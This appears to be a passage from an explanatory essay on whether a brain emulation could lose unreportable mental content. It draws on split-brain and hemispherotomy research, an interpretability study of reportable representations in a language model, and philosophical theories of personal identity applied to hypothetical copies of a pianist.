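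Michael Cohen and Daniel Dennett replied in 2011 that people may experience a few letters clearly and the rest only as vague letter-like shapes. The brain could unconsciously hold more detail about the other letters until the tone picks out a row. A 2009 experiment by Vincent de Gardelle and his colleagues gives this some support. They replaced some of the letters outside the chosen row with rotated or mirror-image ones, and people often believed they had seen ordinary letters. So people's impression of having seen every letter is not good evidence that they experienced each one in detail.

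Cohen and Dennett also had a more general objection. They imagined a patient whose colour areas still work but have been surgically disconnected from every part of the brain involved in reasoning and speech. The patient looks at a red apple and sincerely says that he sees no colour. A defender of experience without access could insist that he still experiences red. Cohen and Dennett thought that no possible observation could confirm or refute this claim, and that it had no place in science. Block answers that scientists often accept things they can't observe directly when these best explain what they can observe.

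Also in 2011, Ian Phillips challenged a different step of the argument, Block's assumption that the experience of the letters is complete before the tone sounds. The brain takes a few hundred milliseconds to determine what a person sees, and later events can affect the result. Perhaps people see the top row in detail because they heard the high tone. If so, they may never experience all nine letters in detail on a single trial, but only the row that the tone indicates. Claire Sergent and her colleagues later found that drawing people's attention to where a faint pattern had been, up to 400 milliseconds after it disappeared, made them more likely to see it. That makes Phillips's proposal plausible, though it doesn't show that the tones worked in this way.

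Sperling's results fit all three accounts. Even if Block is right that people experience more letters than they can report at once, the results don't reveal a fixed set of unreportable letters, because people could have named most of any row if the tone for that row had sounded. An engineer who wanted to delete the unreportable letters would therefore have no definite set to delete.

### Two hemispheres in one head

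The corpus callosum is a bundle of about 200 million nerve fibres that joins the brain's two hemispheres. Surgeons have sometimes cut it to stop severe epileptic seizures from spreading. Starting in the 1960s, Roger Sperry and Michael Gazzaniga tested people who had had this operation by flashing pictures to one side of the point they were looking at. Signals from the left half of the visual field go to the right hemisphere, and signals from the right half go to the left hemisphere, which controls speech in most people.

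When a picture of a spoon appeared on the left, patients typically said they had seen nothing. But the left hand, which the right hemisphere controls, could find a spoon by touch among hidden objects. The picture could guide the hand but not speech, as the claim about function predicts.

Patients could also be wrong about why they did something. In the 1970s, Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux showed a teenager known as P.S. a chicken's claw on the right and a snowy scene on the left. Asked to choose matching pictures from a set in front of him, he pointed to a chicken with his right hand and a shovel with his left. Asked why, he said that the claw went with the chicken, and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. His left hemisphere had no information about the snow. Gazzaniga concluded that it contains an "interpreter", a system that produces explanations for a person's behaviour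 even when it lacks the facts. A copy that had lost half its contents might therefore insist that nothing was missing, and give fluent reasons for whatever it did.

P.S.'s right hemisphere could answer some questions by arranging letter tiles with his left hand. When asked what job he wanted, he spelled out "automobile race", although he told the researchers aloud that he wanted to be a draughtsman. Few patients had this much language in the right hemisphere, but his case shows that a part of the mind that seems unable to report may only be unable to speak.

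A patient's hands sometimes conflict. *An evidence-based critical review of the mind-brain identity theory* describes a patient who knows what she wants to wear while one hand reaches for something else. Such patients complain of an annoying problem with a limb and do not report a second personality. But most of these descriptions come from the hemisphere that controls speech, so they are poor evidence about what the other hemisphere might experience.

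Researchers have disagreed for decades about how many conscious minds a split-brain patient has. *Hemispheric disparity theory* lists three statements that cannot all be true: each person has one mind that comes from one integrated brain, cutting the connection between the hemispheres produces two separate conscious experiences, and the patients' experience is largely unified. Sperry rejected the third. So did Giulio Tononi, who argued in *An information integration theory of consciousness* (2004) that each hemisphere has its own private experience after the operation. In his simplified model, cutting the connections turns one highly integrated system into two smaller ones. The two still share a little, such as emotional arousal, through structures below the cortex.

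In 2017, Yair Pinto and his colleagues reported results that fit this account poorly. They tested two patients whose corpus callosum had been completely cut in surgery. As expected, the patients couldn't say whether a shape on the left matched one on the right. But they could tell that something had appeared anywhere in the visual field, and roughly where, equally well with either hand or in speech, even on trials where they felt confident. They could also often identify what had appeared. Pinto's team concluded that the operation had divided perception without creating two conscious perceivers. In *Visual integration across fixation* (2023), Pinto, Villa and colleagues similarly found that automatic processes were split and conscious ones were unified.

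Critics, including Gazzaniga, offered other explanations. Some information may cross through the brainstem and other deep structures, which the surgery leaves intact. Each hemisphere also has some control over the arm on its own side. And one hemisphere can cue the other through the body, for instance by moving the head slightly towards the picture. Any of these could let a patient say where something had appeared even if there were two streams of experience. But the older results don't prove that there are two streams, because a single mind might also have trouble moving information between parts of the brain. De Haan, Corballis and colleagues (2020), who included Pinto and some of his critics, concluded in *Split-Brain* that the evidence was not enough to decide.

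Split-brain patients are strong evidence that reportable and unreportable mental contents can function separately. They are much weaker evidence that one can be removed from the other, because the two hemispheres still share a brainstem, body and blood supply.

A better test of removal is a patient whom the psychologist Aaron Smith described in 1966. Surgeons had removed the man's left hemisphere when he was 47 because of a tumour. At first he could say little apart from swear words and short phrases, but he understood much of what people said to him, solved non-verbal problems and could sing familiar songs. So a right hemisphere can work without the speaking one. But he could also convey a good deal by pointing, so the right hemisphere was not a store of unreportable contents. The surgeons divided his brain by anatomy, which left some of what he could communicate on each side of the cut.

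### Cortex with no way out

The right hemisphere of a split-brain patient can still move a hand, but cortex isolated by a hemispherotomy can't move anything. In this operation, surgeons disconnect much or all of one hemisphere from the rest of the brain but leave it in the skull with its blood supply. The isolated cortex gets no signals from the senses, so nobody can ask it a question. The patient, who talks and goes about life with the other hemisphere, can't say what is happening in it.

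Tim Bayne, Anil Seth and Marcello Massimini asked in 2020 whether a disconnected hemisphere could be an "island of awareness", a stream of consciousness that is not shaped by sensory input from the outside world or the body and cannot be expressed through movement. They also considered brains kept alive outside the body and clumps of brain tissue grown from stem cells. They suggested looking for the kind of activity that distinguishes conscious people from unconscious ones, since none of this tissue can report anything.

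In a 2025 study, Michele Colombo and colleagues, including all three of these authors, did this with scalp electrodes on ten awake children, before and after hemispherotomy. After surgery, the isolated cortex produced large, slow waves, fewer than two per second, much like those of deep sleep, and these were still present months or years later. Activity in the connected hemisphere looked like wakefulness.

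The team also measured how steeply the strength of the signal falls as its frequency rises. Roughly,

P(f) = c / f^β

where P is the power at frequency f, c is a constant and β is the steepness. If β is 2, the power at 20 cycles per second is a hundredth of the power at 2 cycles per second. If β is 3, it is a thousandth. Deep sleep and many anaesthetics make the slope steeper. In the isolated cortex, it was as steep as in deep dreamless sleep, deep anaesthesia or the vegetative state.

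This is the best available evidence about a large piece of human cortex that cannot report. It suggests that the tissue is probably not conscious, but does not prove it. Researchers chose these measures because they track consciousness in people with whole brains, many of whom can describe their experiences or say afterwards that they had none. Slow waves also don't rule out experience, since people woken from sleep with slow waves sometimes report dreams. Disease had damaged these hemispheres before surgery, although recordings from that time make it unlikely that damage alone explains the findings.

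The surgeons cut the cortex off from the speaking hemisphere and also from the brainstem and thalamus, which help keep a healthy cortex awake. The slow waves may come from losing that support, not from losing the ability to report. In an emulation, engineers could do an experiment that surgeons cannot do with a patient: cut the links to speech and movement but keep feeding in simulated arousal signals. The cortex might then stay in a waking pattern.

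### What a language model is ready to say

Neuroscientists can't yet find and suppress all the reportable contents of a living brain. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, have tried something close to this in a language model. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), they looked for internal states that make the model ready to say a particular word, whether or not it goes on to say it.

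A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it holds a long list of numbers, and it updates the list through a series of layers. The last list determines how likely each possible next token is. The team measured how a tiny change in the list at an earlier layer affects the final lists for that token and later ones, and averaged this over 1,000 passages:

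J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

Here h_ℓ,t is the list of numbers at layer ℓ for token t, and t′ is the same token or a later one. If W is the table that the model uses to turn its final list into a score for every token, then, leaving out a rescaling step,

scores = W · J_ℓ · h_ℓ

gives a ranking of the words that the state at layer ℓ makes the model ready to say. Each word has its own direction, a pattern across the numbers that raises its score. The averaging removes effects that are peculiar to one passage and keeps those that make a word sayable in general. The team calls the method the Jacobian lens, and the states made up of a few of these word directions the J-space.

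The J-space is small. At a typical point in the middle layers, about 25 word directions are active, and they account for at most 10% of the variation in the model's internal activity. Many of these directions overlap in meaning. When the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six of them were present at once across all the middle layers, and one or two at any single layer.

This small part has a large effect on what the model reports. The researchers asked the model to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. They split the model's representation of each item into the part inside the J-space, which made up only 6 or 7% of the representation's variation, and the rest. Swapping the J-space part for that of another item put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials. Swapping the rest did so in only 5% of trials, and in none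 when the researchers also stopped the new item from entering the J-space later.

The model can use information without routing it through the J-space. When the team replaced "Spanish" with "French" there while the model was processing a Spanish passage, it identified the passage as French and named Victor Hugo as an author who wrote in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, it did so in fluent Spanish. The model also tracks how many characters are in a line so that it can break lines at the right width. This number was absent from the J-space while the model was only continuing the text, but appeared there when someone asked for it. Gurnee and his co-authors compare this with blindsight, in which people with damage to the brain's visual areas can guess where something is while denying that they see it.

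The team then suppressed the ten most active word directions at every token, across a band of layers, except for words the model was about to say. The model could still write fluently, judge whether a text was positive or negative, answer multiple-choice questions and find facts in a passage. With the strongest suppression, its accuracy fell almost to zero on questions that needed an unstated intermediate step, such as how many legs the animal that spins webs has. Its summaries, translations and sonnets became worse than those of a much smaller model. It did better on mathematical problems when it could write out its working, presumably because the intermediate steps were then on the page.

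In this model, the state that makes content available for report also carries much of its silent reasoning. When that state was suppressed, the model lost much of this reasoning but kept talking. This is almost the reverse of severe aphasia, in which people lose language but can still reason. Speaking and reporting are different abilities, so a test that only checks whether a copy can talk would not show whether it can report.

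One reason for caution is that Anthropic was studying its own product, although it published the method and invited outside comment. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind reports in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* that he reproduced the core findings in another company's model. In the same collection, Patrick Butlin and three colleagues point out that the lens detects only single tokens and probably misses ideas that have no one-word name. They accept that some representations are specially available for report and reasoning, but are less sure that these form a single connected stream. If they don't, there may be many small reportable parts that happen to share a property, rather than one thing that can be separated from the rest.

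The other commentary, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, is by Dehaene and Naccache, two neuroscientists who helped develop global workspace theory, the theory behind the project. According to this theory, many specialised processes run in the brain unconsciously, and a content becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to all of them. Dehaene and Naccache call the finding a landmark and see several of the theory's features in the model, such as limited capacity and use of the same content in many tasks. They also list important differences. The brain keeps a content active through loops of signals, while the model passes information through its layers in one direction for each token. The model also has no body and doesn't form lasting memories of a conversation. They suggest that a suitably divided model might have two workspaces that sometimes disagree, like the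 hemispheres of a split-brain patient, but nobody has built one.

All of these results concern access. They don't show that the model feels anything, and Gurnee and his colleagues take no position on whether it does. Anthropic repeats the point in a summary for general readers, *A global workspace in language models* (2026). With the J-space suppressed, the model used flatter, more mechanical language to describe both its own experience and imaginary people's feelings, so the flatter language seems to reflect a change in how the model writes rather than the loss of a feeling.

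Dehaene and Naccache would reject the idea that feeling is a further question, because they expect the puzzle of phenomenal consciousness to disappear once scientists understand access in enough detail. Butlin and his colleagues remain highly uncertain whether language models have experiences, partly because a workspace might be enough for consciousness only when combined with other things all human brains share, such as living cells. Their uncertainty seems safer, since the experiments compared what the model did with and without certain representations and could not measure feeling.

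### Content that nobody could ever communicate

Someone might object that the search for an unreportable part is confused, because content that nobody could communicate is not content at all. This objection usually comes from Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations*. He imagined a man who writes "S" in a diary whenever he has a certain sensation that nobody else could know about. To use the sign correctly, the man must be able to tell whether today's sensation is the same kind as yesterday's. But he has only his impression that it is, so "whatever is going to seem right to me is right". Wittgenstein concluded that it makes no sense to call the man's use of the sign right, so the sign has no meaning.

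In another passage, everyone has a box and calls what is in it a "beetle", but nobody can look into anyone else's box. People would use the word in the same way even if their boxes held different things or nothing at all. On the objector's reading, an engineer who omits the part of the cyclist's mind that can't be communicated has left nothing out.

The argument doesn't apply to most of what people can't put into words. If the cyclist says her handlebars feel different, her mechanic can check whether she is right. The spoon that a split-brain patient couldn't name affected what the patient's left hand picked up. Before anyone asked the language model for its character count, the line breaks showed whether the count was right. In each case, other people can observe the difference between being right and only seeming right, so the content isn't private in Wittgenstein's sense, even if it can't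 be said or hasn't been.

His argument is also about what words can mean. When an imagined critic accused him of treating sensation as nothing, he answered that it was "not a *something*, but not a *nothing* either". To conclude that incommunicable experience doesn't exist, the objector must further assume that a claim nobody could ever check is meaningless. Few philosophers now accept that premise in general, since many claims about the distant past seem to be true or false even though nobody will ever be able to check them.

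The objection is strongest against a supposed mental content that makes no difference to behaviour, to the rest of the brain or to any measurement. Nobody could say what would count as copying it correctly, so an engineer couldn't include it in a specification. An isolated hemisphere is different because researchers can record its activity, and if surgeons could reconnect it, that activity might affect what the patient did next.

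### Where an engineer would cut

To remove the reportable part of an emulation, engineers would first have to find it, and it may not occupy cells of its own. In the language model, the word directions run through the same units that carry everything else. Two cells are enough to show why this matters. Let a and b be their activities, measured as differences from their usual rates, and suppose that the strength of one reportable content is

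r = 0.6a + 0.8b

and the strength of one silent content is

s = 0.8a − 0.6b

| What the engineers do | a | b | Reportable content, r | Silent content, s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| Delete the first cell | 0 | 5 | 4 | −3 |
| Delete the second cell | 10 | 0 | 6 | 8 |
| Subtract the reportable pattern | 4 | −3 | 0 | 5 |

Deleting either cell distorts both contents and removes neither. Subtracting the reportable pattern, 10 × (0.6, 0.8), removes one content and leaves the other unchanged. Gurnee and his colleagues did essentially this with the model. But both cells keep running, and the engineers have to repeat the subtraction whenever the network produces the pattern again. They have suppressed a content without separating a part, so the claim about function can be true while the claim about removal is false.

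Brains, by contrast, may have a distinct set of cells that engineers could delete. Dehaene and Naccache think it likely that evolution produced special workspace cells, large neurons with long fibres that reach across the cortex. But on their theory these cells mainly amplify and share information that specialised areas have produced. Without them, the cyclist's emulation would still have the visual memory of the van but might be unable to do anything deliberate with it. Keeping only these cells would leave the emulation able to share information but with hardly any to share.

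What she can report also depends on processes she can't report, such as those that retrieve her memory of the van and find the words for it. Similarly, the language model's J-space is nearly empty for the first third of the layers and fills only after other processing. Nobody has run a J-space on its own, and it is unclear what it would do.

The results on unstated reasoning steps suggest that the silent processes also rely on the reportable ones. In a further experiment, based on a suggestion by Dehaene and Naccache, researchers gave the model a passage that hinted at France without naming it, then asked it to name either that country or a different one. When they suppressed "France" in the early part of the J-space, the model could still name France when asked to. But when asked for a different country, it named France by mistake about five times as often as it did without the suppression.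 The model needed the reportable representation to hold back an automatic answer. An emulation of the cyclist without such representations might still ride along the towpath, but might be unable to avoid taking the usual turn when she had planned a different route.

If the engineers made the cut anyway and something kept running, they would need to know what the silent remainder was like, especially because it might be able to suffer. They could read the activity of every cell, which no neuroscientist can do with a patient, and might work out that the remainder was representing a canal and a white van. They would then know what information it held, but not whether it experienced anything. They could look for slow waves, but a measure that works for whole human brains might not work for half a brain in software. On Cohen and Dennett's view, there would be no further fact to find, while on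 Block's there might be one that the engineers could only infer.

The engineers could also reconnect the remainder to the speaking part after an hour, as they might with a language network they had switched off. If the emulation then described an hour on the canal, this would show that the remainder had stored information about it. They still couldn't tell whether the emulation was remembering an experience or making up an explanation for traces in its memory, as P.S. did for choosing the shovel.

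## What a partial copy means for personal identity

Many people who want their brain emulated hope to survive as the emulation. Engineers could test what an emulation remembers and can do, even after cutting out some of its circuits, but the tests would not show whether the original person had survived. That depends on what makes someone the same person at two different times, a question philosophers call the problem of personal identity. "Same" here means numerically identical, or one and the same individual, so identical twins are not the same person however alike they are.

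### Three copies of a pianist

A hypothetical pianist dies at 70, leaving a diary, hundreds of letters and many interviews. As a girl she stopped playing in the middle of a school concert because she saw her father walk out, and she never told anyone why. She also played one slow movement by Schubert in a way that her pupils could recognise from the next room, though neither she nor they could describe it.

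Engineers make three copies of her. The first is a record-based copy built from her words alone. It contains what she wrote and said, but not why she stopped playing at the concert, and it lacks her touch. The second is a full emulation made from a scan of her brain. Suppose the scan captured everything it needed to, so this copy remembers her father leaving and can play the Schubert if it has suitable arms. The third is the same emulation with its language network disabled. Evidence from aphasia suggests that this wordless emulation would still remember the concert and play the Schubert, but could not talk about either, even silently to itself.

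Suppose also that all three copies are conscious, which is a large assumption, especially for the record-based copy. Chalmers points out that if an upload has no experiences, the person arguably no longer exists, however good the copy is in other ways.

### Memory and the right kind of cause

John Locke gave the classic account of personal identity in a chapter he added to *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* in 1694. He thought someone today is the same person as someone in the past if she can remember that person's actions and thoughts as her own. In his example, the soul of a prince enters the body of a cobbler and brings the prince's memories with it. Locke thought everyone would agree that the result was the same person as the prince, and responsible only for what the prince had done.

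Locke's test concerns what a person can remember, whether or not she can say it, so the wordless emulation passes as well as the full one. The record-based copy might say "I remember my first concert in Vienna", but it would know about the concert only from a letter. A biographer could learn the same fact from that letter without being the same person as the pianist.

Locke's test has well-known problems. In 1785, Thomas Reid imagined a boy who is flogged for robbing an orchard, captures an enemy flag as a young officer and later becomes a general. The officer remembers the flogging, and the general remembers capturing the flag but has forgotten the flogging. By Locke's test, the general is the officer and the officer is the boy, but the general is not the boy, which is impossible. Joseph Butler had already objected that the test is circular, because someone truly remembers an experience,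 rather than just seeming to, only if she is the person who had it.

Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) offers a theory that avoids both problems. The theory is based on direct psychological connections, such as the one between an experience and a later memory of it, or between an intention and the act that carries it out. A belief, desire or character trait that lasts also counts. Two people at different times are strongly connected if they share at least half as many connections as normally hold from one day to the next. They are psychologically continuous if a chain of overlapping strong connections links them.

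Suppose, for example, that the pianist loses a tenth of her connections every year and forms new ones. After seven years,

0.9⁷ ≈ 0.48

so fewer than half of the original connections remain. She is no longer strongly connected to the woman she was seven years earlier, but she is continuous with her because each year overlaps heavily with the next. In the same way, the general is continuous with the boy. To avoid Butler's circle, Parfit used an idea from Sydney Shoemaker, a broader kind of memory that requires only that somebody had the experience and that it caused the later memory in the right way.

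Parfit described three versions of the theory, which differ in what they count as the right way. The narrow version requires the normal cause, which for memory is the continued existence of the brain, so it rules out all three copies. The wide version accepts any reliable cause, and the widest accepts any cause. Parfit thought that any cause is enough for what matters in survival.

Even the widest version requires some causal link between the person and the copy. The pianist's letters can connect her love of Schubert with the record-based copy's statements about him. But if the copy says that she was nervous before concerts only because most pianists are, her own nerves did not cause the answer, and it connects the copy to her no more than a lucky guess would. Like the survey copies built only from demographic details, a record-based copy can be right about someone without being closely connected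 to her.

Parfit also thought that what matters in survival comes in degrees. Suppose 1,000 connections normally hold from one day to the next, and the full emulation keeps 950 of them, the wordless one 750 and the record-based copy 150. These numbers are invented. Nobody knows how to count real connections, or how much more the memory of her father should weigh than the memory of a bus ride. But if the proportions were roughly right, the wordless emulation would keep most of what matters in her survival and the record-based copy would keep a little.

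The wordless emulation's score also depends on whether the contents of its disabled language network count. A sleeping woman still believes that Schubert was Austrian, although she isn't using the belief. What the network stores seems to have a similar status if the engineers have only switched it off and could restart it, but if they have deleted it, the connections that held those contents are gone.

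### Living a story

Marya Schechtman argues in *The Constitution of Selves* (1996) that philosophers have paid too much attention to whether a later person is the same as an earlier one. People often want to know which actions, feelings and traits are truly someone's own. She answers that people make these their own by understanding their lives as unfolding stories. Such a story is mostly implicit, but it has to fit the basic facts, and the person must be able to explain parts of it when asked.

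By a story, Schechtman means one that shapes how someone experiences things as they happen, so it isn't enough that the record-based copy has the pianist's story in her own words. When a man in the third row stood up to leave, she felt a dread that went back to the school concert. The copy could describe the concerts she wrote about, but it would not feel that dread, and its version of her life lacks the school concert that explained it.

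The wordless emulation could feel the dread but couldn't explain it, except perhaps by pointing at a photograph of her father. Under a strict reading of Schechtman's requirement, this would count against it. But under the same reading, a stroke that took away someone's language could also take away much of what made her a person, which is hard to believe of patients who still plan, reason and recognise their families. In *Staying Alive* (2014), Schechtman gave more weight to a person's place among other people, who can keep including her in their shared life when she can't tell her own story. On that view, much would depend on how the pianist's family and pupils treated the wordless emulation.

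In *Against Narrativity* (2004), Galen Strawson disputes both the claim that people naturally experience their lives as stories and the claim that they should. He says he knows the facts of his own past but has little sense that the self he is now was there. His evidence is mostly his own experience and that of some writers, but a few genuine exceptions are enough to refute a claim about everyone. Schechtman could reply that a story may shape people's experience without their noticing, though the more implicit she allows it to be, the harder her claim is to test.

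Strawson adds that the past can shape someone without her remembering it, as years of practice shape a musician's playing. The pianist forgot almost every hour she spent at the keyboard, but those hours produced her touch. Both emulations would keep this effect of her practice, whereas the record-based copy might know the dates of her lessons. Strawson's essay is about how people experience their lives and how they ought to live, so it doesn't offer a rival test of survival.

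### The woman on the piano stool

In *The Human Animal* (1997), Eric Olson argues that each of us is an animal, a living human organism. When a pianist sits on a stool, there is certainly a human animal there, and it seems able to think because it has a working brain. If the pianist were something other than this animal, there would be two thinkers on the stool, and she could never know which one she was. Olson concludes that she is the animal.

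An animal doesn't need memories to go on existing. The pianist was once a fetus, and she could have survived for years in a vegetative state. On this view, she died when her body did, and none of the three copies is her, no matter how much unspoken content it keeps or how much it can say.

The usual objection to Olson's view is that if surgeons moved the pianist's cerebrum, the part of the brain most involved in thought and memory, into another woman's head, most people would say that the pianist had gone with it. Olson has to say that she stays behind without it. But he accepts that people might have good reason to care about the woman who received the cerebrum. A follower of Olson could therefore prefer the full emulation to the record-based copy while denying that either was the pianist.

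| Theory | Record-based copy | Full emulation | Wordless emulation | Does losing unspoken content matter? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locke | Not her | Her | Her | Yes, if she could have remembered it |
| Parfit (any cause) | Keeps a little of what matters | Keeps nearly all | Keeps most | Yes, all kinds |
| Schechtman (1996) | Lacks the lived story | Continues the story | Doubtful | Where it shapes the story |
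| Olson | Not her | Not her | Not her | No |

The pianist's secret memory of the concert and her touch are both unspoken, but Locke's test counts only the memory, because a skill is not a memory of having done something. An emulation with all her skills and none of her memories would fail Locke's test, but Parfit could say that part of what mattered had survived.

### Two copies from one scan

Suppose that the engineers run the full emulation on two computers. Call the pianist P and the copies A and B. Each copy is equally like her and has her memories for the same reason, so if one is her, the other should be too. But

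if P = A and P = B, then A = B

and that is false, since A might be playing Schubert while B is asleep.

A common reply is that she survives as a copy only if there is no second one. Olson, in *The Central Dogma Of Transhumanism*, objects that this is arbitrary, because starting the second computer has no effect on the first. The rule also implies that she would cease to exist if the scan left her brain unharmed, because both the living woman and the emulation would then be continuous with her. Yet to her it might have been like an ordinary hospital scan. By the same rule, if Martians were secretly copying Olson's brain as he wrote, he could cease to exist in the middle of a sentence without anyone noticing.

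Parfit accepted that whether a person is identical to her copy can depend on something as trivial as whether a second computer is running another copy, and he concluded that identity is not what matters. In his view, each copy is related to her in a way that would count as survival if it were the only one, so she has good reason to care about both, and having two such futures is about as good as having one. *Reasons for persons*, an essay that mostly agrees with Parfit, says he still has to explain why nearly everyone is so sure that being the same person involves more than this relation.

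Another view, the closest-continuer theory, holds that she survives as whatever later being most closely continues her. If the engineers run the full emulation and the wordless one side by side, she survives as the full one, because it is closer to her. If they then switch on the wordless emulation's language network, the two are equally close to her. If they instead delete the full emulation, the wordless one becomes her, though nothing about it has changed. It is hard to believe that someone's survival could depend on what engineers did to a different computer.

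Michael Cerullo, who works with two foundations that promote emulation and brain preservation, argues that a copied person survives as both copies. People can survive the loss of either hemisphere of the brain. He reasons that if surgeons separated someone's hemispheres and kept both alive, the person should continue in each, because what happens to one hemisphere can't affect whether the person survives in the other. He thinks the same is true of uploads, and that Parfit doesn't address whether people's consciousness will continue, which is what they most want to know.

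Cerullo avoids the contradiction by not claiming numerical identity. He uses "personal identity" to mean that consciousness continues from one being to another, and it could continue in two beings at once. But this brings him much closer to Parfit than he suggests. He adds the claim that the original person's stream of consciousness continues in each copy. The copies would say that it did, but they would say the same if each had a new stream that began with the original person's memories. Evidence from split-brain patients can't settle the matter, since researchers still disagree about how many streams of consciousness these patients have.

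Olson also argues that if uploading can move a person, it is unclear what would make one result the original and another a replica. He imagines a British society that wants a replica of Wittgenstein to question about his work, to spare the man himself, and an Austrian society that wants Wittgenstein himself back. Both have the same scan of his brain, and each would have to do exactly the same thing with it to get what it wants.

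Goldwater, in *Uploads, Faxes, and You*, argues that minds could be uploaded only if they were abstract objects, like novels. The pianist could then have many instances, just as a book has many copies. He notes that the leading theories of personal identity treat a mind as a particular thing, and would have to give up that view. Brenner (2024), in *Personal Ontology and Life after Death, Part 2*, considers whether an uploaded person would be a soul, a computer, a pattern or a simulated object, and finds problems with each. He doubts that copying people's mental states could move them into a computer, whatever people are now.

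### Chalmers's two arguments

Chalmers thinks that a good enough upload would be conscious, but he treats whether the person would survive as a separate question. A molecule-for-molecule twin of him would have the same kind of experiences, but he would still die if he were killed. Having the same organisation as someone is therefore not enough to be that person. He gives one argument against surviving an upload and one in favour.

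1. If a scan leaves her brain intact and an emulation starts running while she is at home practising, the emulation is not her.
2. If it is not her in that case, it is not her when the scan destroys her brain.
3. So she does not survive a scan that destroys her brain.

The optimistic argument starts from gradual replacement.

1. If surgeons replaced 1% of her brain each month with chips that did the same job, she would still be there after 100 months.
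2. If she would survive slow replacement, she would survive having her whole brain replaced at once.
3. So she survives a scan that destroys her brain and starts an emulation.

To support the first step, Chalmers says it is hard to see how changing 1% of a brain could turn someone into a different person. He adds that if one neuron could make the difference, the ordinary death of brain cells might be killing people all the time. But the small size of each change proves little by itself. If surgeons removed 1% of a person's brain each month without replacing it, each step would also be small, and the person would be dead by the end.

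His better reason is that the chips keep her conscious and functioning throughout. If her consciousness continues from each moment to the next, it forms a single stream, and he thinks this is very strong grounds for saying she survives. In support of the second step, he imagines speeding up the replacement from years to hours, minutes and seconds, and asks at what speed she would stop surviving. But at the highest speeds large parts of her brain change at once, so it is less certain that her stream of consciousness stays continuous, as the argument requires.

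The two conclusions can't both be true. Chalmers thinks the optimist's best reply is to treat the emulation and the living woman as two branches, as Parfit would, and the pessimist's is that the stages in between matter. A ship whose planks the crew replace one by one seems to remain the same ship, but an exact duplicate built from scratch seems to be a new one. Chalmers leans towards optimism but would hesitate before a destructive scan, and he is reasonably confident only about gradual uploading. Current methods of mapping a brain in fine detail slice it after death, so they could lead only to destructive uploading, which he is unsure about.

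His optimistic argument also extends to the wordless emulation. If the pianist would survive as the full emulation, she should also survive if it then lost its language, just as she could have survived a stroke that left her with aphasia. The argument doesn't extend to the record-based copy, because surgeons couldn't turn her brain into a model of her letters by small steps while keeping her other memories and skills at every stage.

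### What people think makes someone the same person

Strohminger and Nichols (2014), in *The essential moral self*, asked people which parts of a mind matter most to identity. In one of their five studies, 148 Americans read about a man called Jim who needed a partial brain transplant after an accident. They rated, from 1 to 7, how strongly they disagreed that the patient was still Jim. The average was 2.3 if his mind was unchanged, 3.7 if he had lost his memories of his life, and 4.8 if he had lost his moral conscience.

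In another study, 209 Americans imagined pills that each removed one trait and rated how much a person would change, from 0% to 100%.

| Type of trait | Average change |
|---|---|
| Morality | 60.7% |
| Personality | 51.8% |
| Desires and preferences | 40.4% |
| Memories | 39.2% |
| Perception | 37.7% |

Scores varied widely among the kinds of memory. Losing traumatic memories scored 65.5% and losing cherished memories of time with parents 53.4%, but losing the ability to play the piano scored only 29.5% and to ride a bicycle 20.4%. The two emotional kinds average 59.5%, almost as high as morality. So people may think that a copy of the pianist would lose a great deal without her memory of her father leaving, and less without her touch at the piano. But the question was about someone who could play the piano, and respondents might have answered differently about someone who had played for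 a living.

Strohminger and Nichols (2015), in *Neurodegeneration and Identity*, then studied real illness. They recruited 248 people, mostly patients' partners, through online support groups. Of the patients, 114 had Alzheimer's disease and 76 had frontotemporal dementia, which often makes people less honest or less caring. Another 58 had amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a form of motor neurone disease that mainly affects movement. Participants rated how far the patient was "still the same person underneath" on a scale from 1 to 5. The averages were 3.37 for Alzheimer's, 2.99 for frontotemporal dementia and 4.22 for amyotrophic lateral sclerosis.

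They also estimated how strongly each change predicted the feeling that the patient had become someone else, holding the other changes constant. One standard deviation more moral change went with 0.73 of a standard deviation more perceived change in identity. For loss of language the figure was 0.15, but the effect was not reliable when the researchers analysed Alzheimer's or frontotemporal dementia separately. Loss of memory had no measurable effect.

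That result doesn't show that memory is unimportant. The main analysis measured moral change with 15 traits but memory loss with a single rating, which made an effect of memory harder to detect. When the researchers used five ratings of memory in the Alzheimer's group, the coefficient for memory was 0.28, too uncertain in a group of that size to distinguish from zero.

If families judged copies as they judge patients, many would probably recognise the wordless emulation as the pianist, as long as it was still kind to her pupils. The record-based copy might sound just as kind, but that would be weak evidence that it would act as she did, because copies of this type predicted people's attitudes much better than they predicted how people shared money.

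These judgements don't settle whether she would survive. *Nothing Personal* (Starmans and Bloom, 2018) argues that many such experiments fail to separate being the same individual from being similar. A soldier's wife who says he came home a different person doesn't mean that she is now married to somebody else. Urminsky and Bartels give the example of someone who says both "I lost my grandmother a long time ago" and "I visited my grandmother today" without feeling inconsistent.

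*One—But Not the Same* describes a study by Kevin Tobia in which people were more willing to say that someone was still the same person if he had become morally better than if he had become worse. That would be odd if they were judging numerical identity, which shouldn't depend on whether a change is for the better. De Freitas and colleagues (2018) reply that the simplest explanation of such findings is that people think moral goodness fundamentally defines a person. Even if people do think this, moral goodness can't be the whole test of survival, because two different people can be equally good. The relatives were also judging patients who still had the same living bodies, and nobody asked them about a copy in a computer.

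### What people who preserve brains expect

In *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis*, McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues (2025) asked people who work on preserving the dying for future revival whether an emulation would count as reviving them. They invited 46 people, mainly through their own professional networks and a conference, and 22 replied between April and June 2025. Sixteen (73%) at least leaned towards expecting that it would be revival and that their experience would continue, including 13 who mostly or fully expected this. Five (23%) at least leaned against, including four who mostly or fully expected that it would not be revival, and one was unsure.

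The sample is tiny, and the authors, who work in the field, acknowledge that practitioners are likely to be more optimistic about it than other scientists. They also mention a survey of people interested in cryonics (preserving bodies or brains at very low temperatures), in which about half thought an emulation would be them in the ways that matter.

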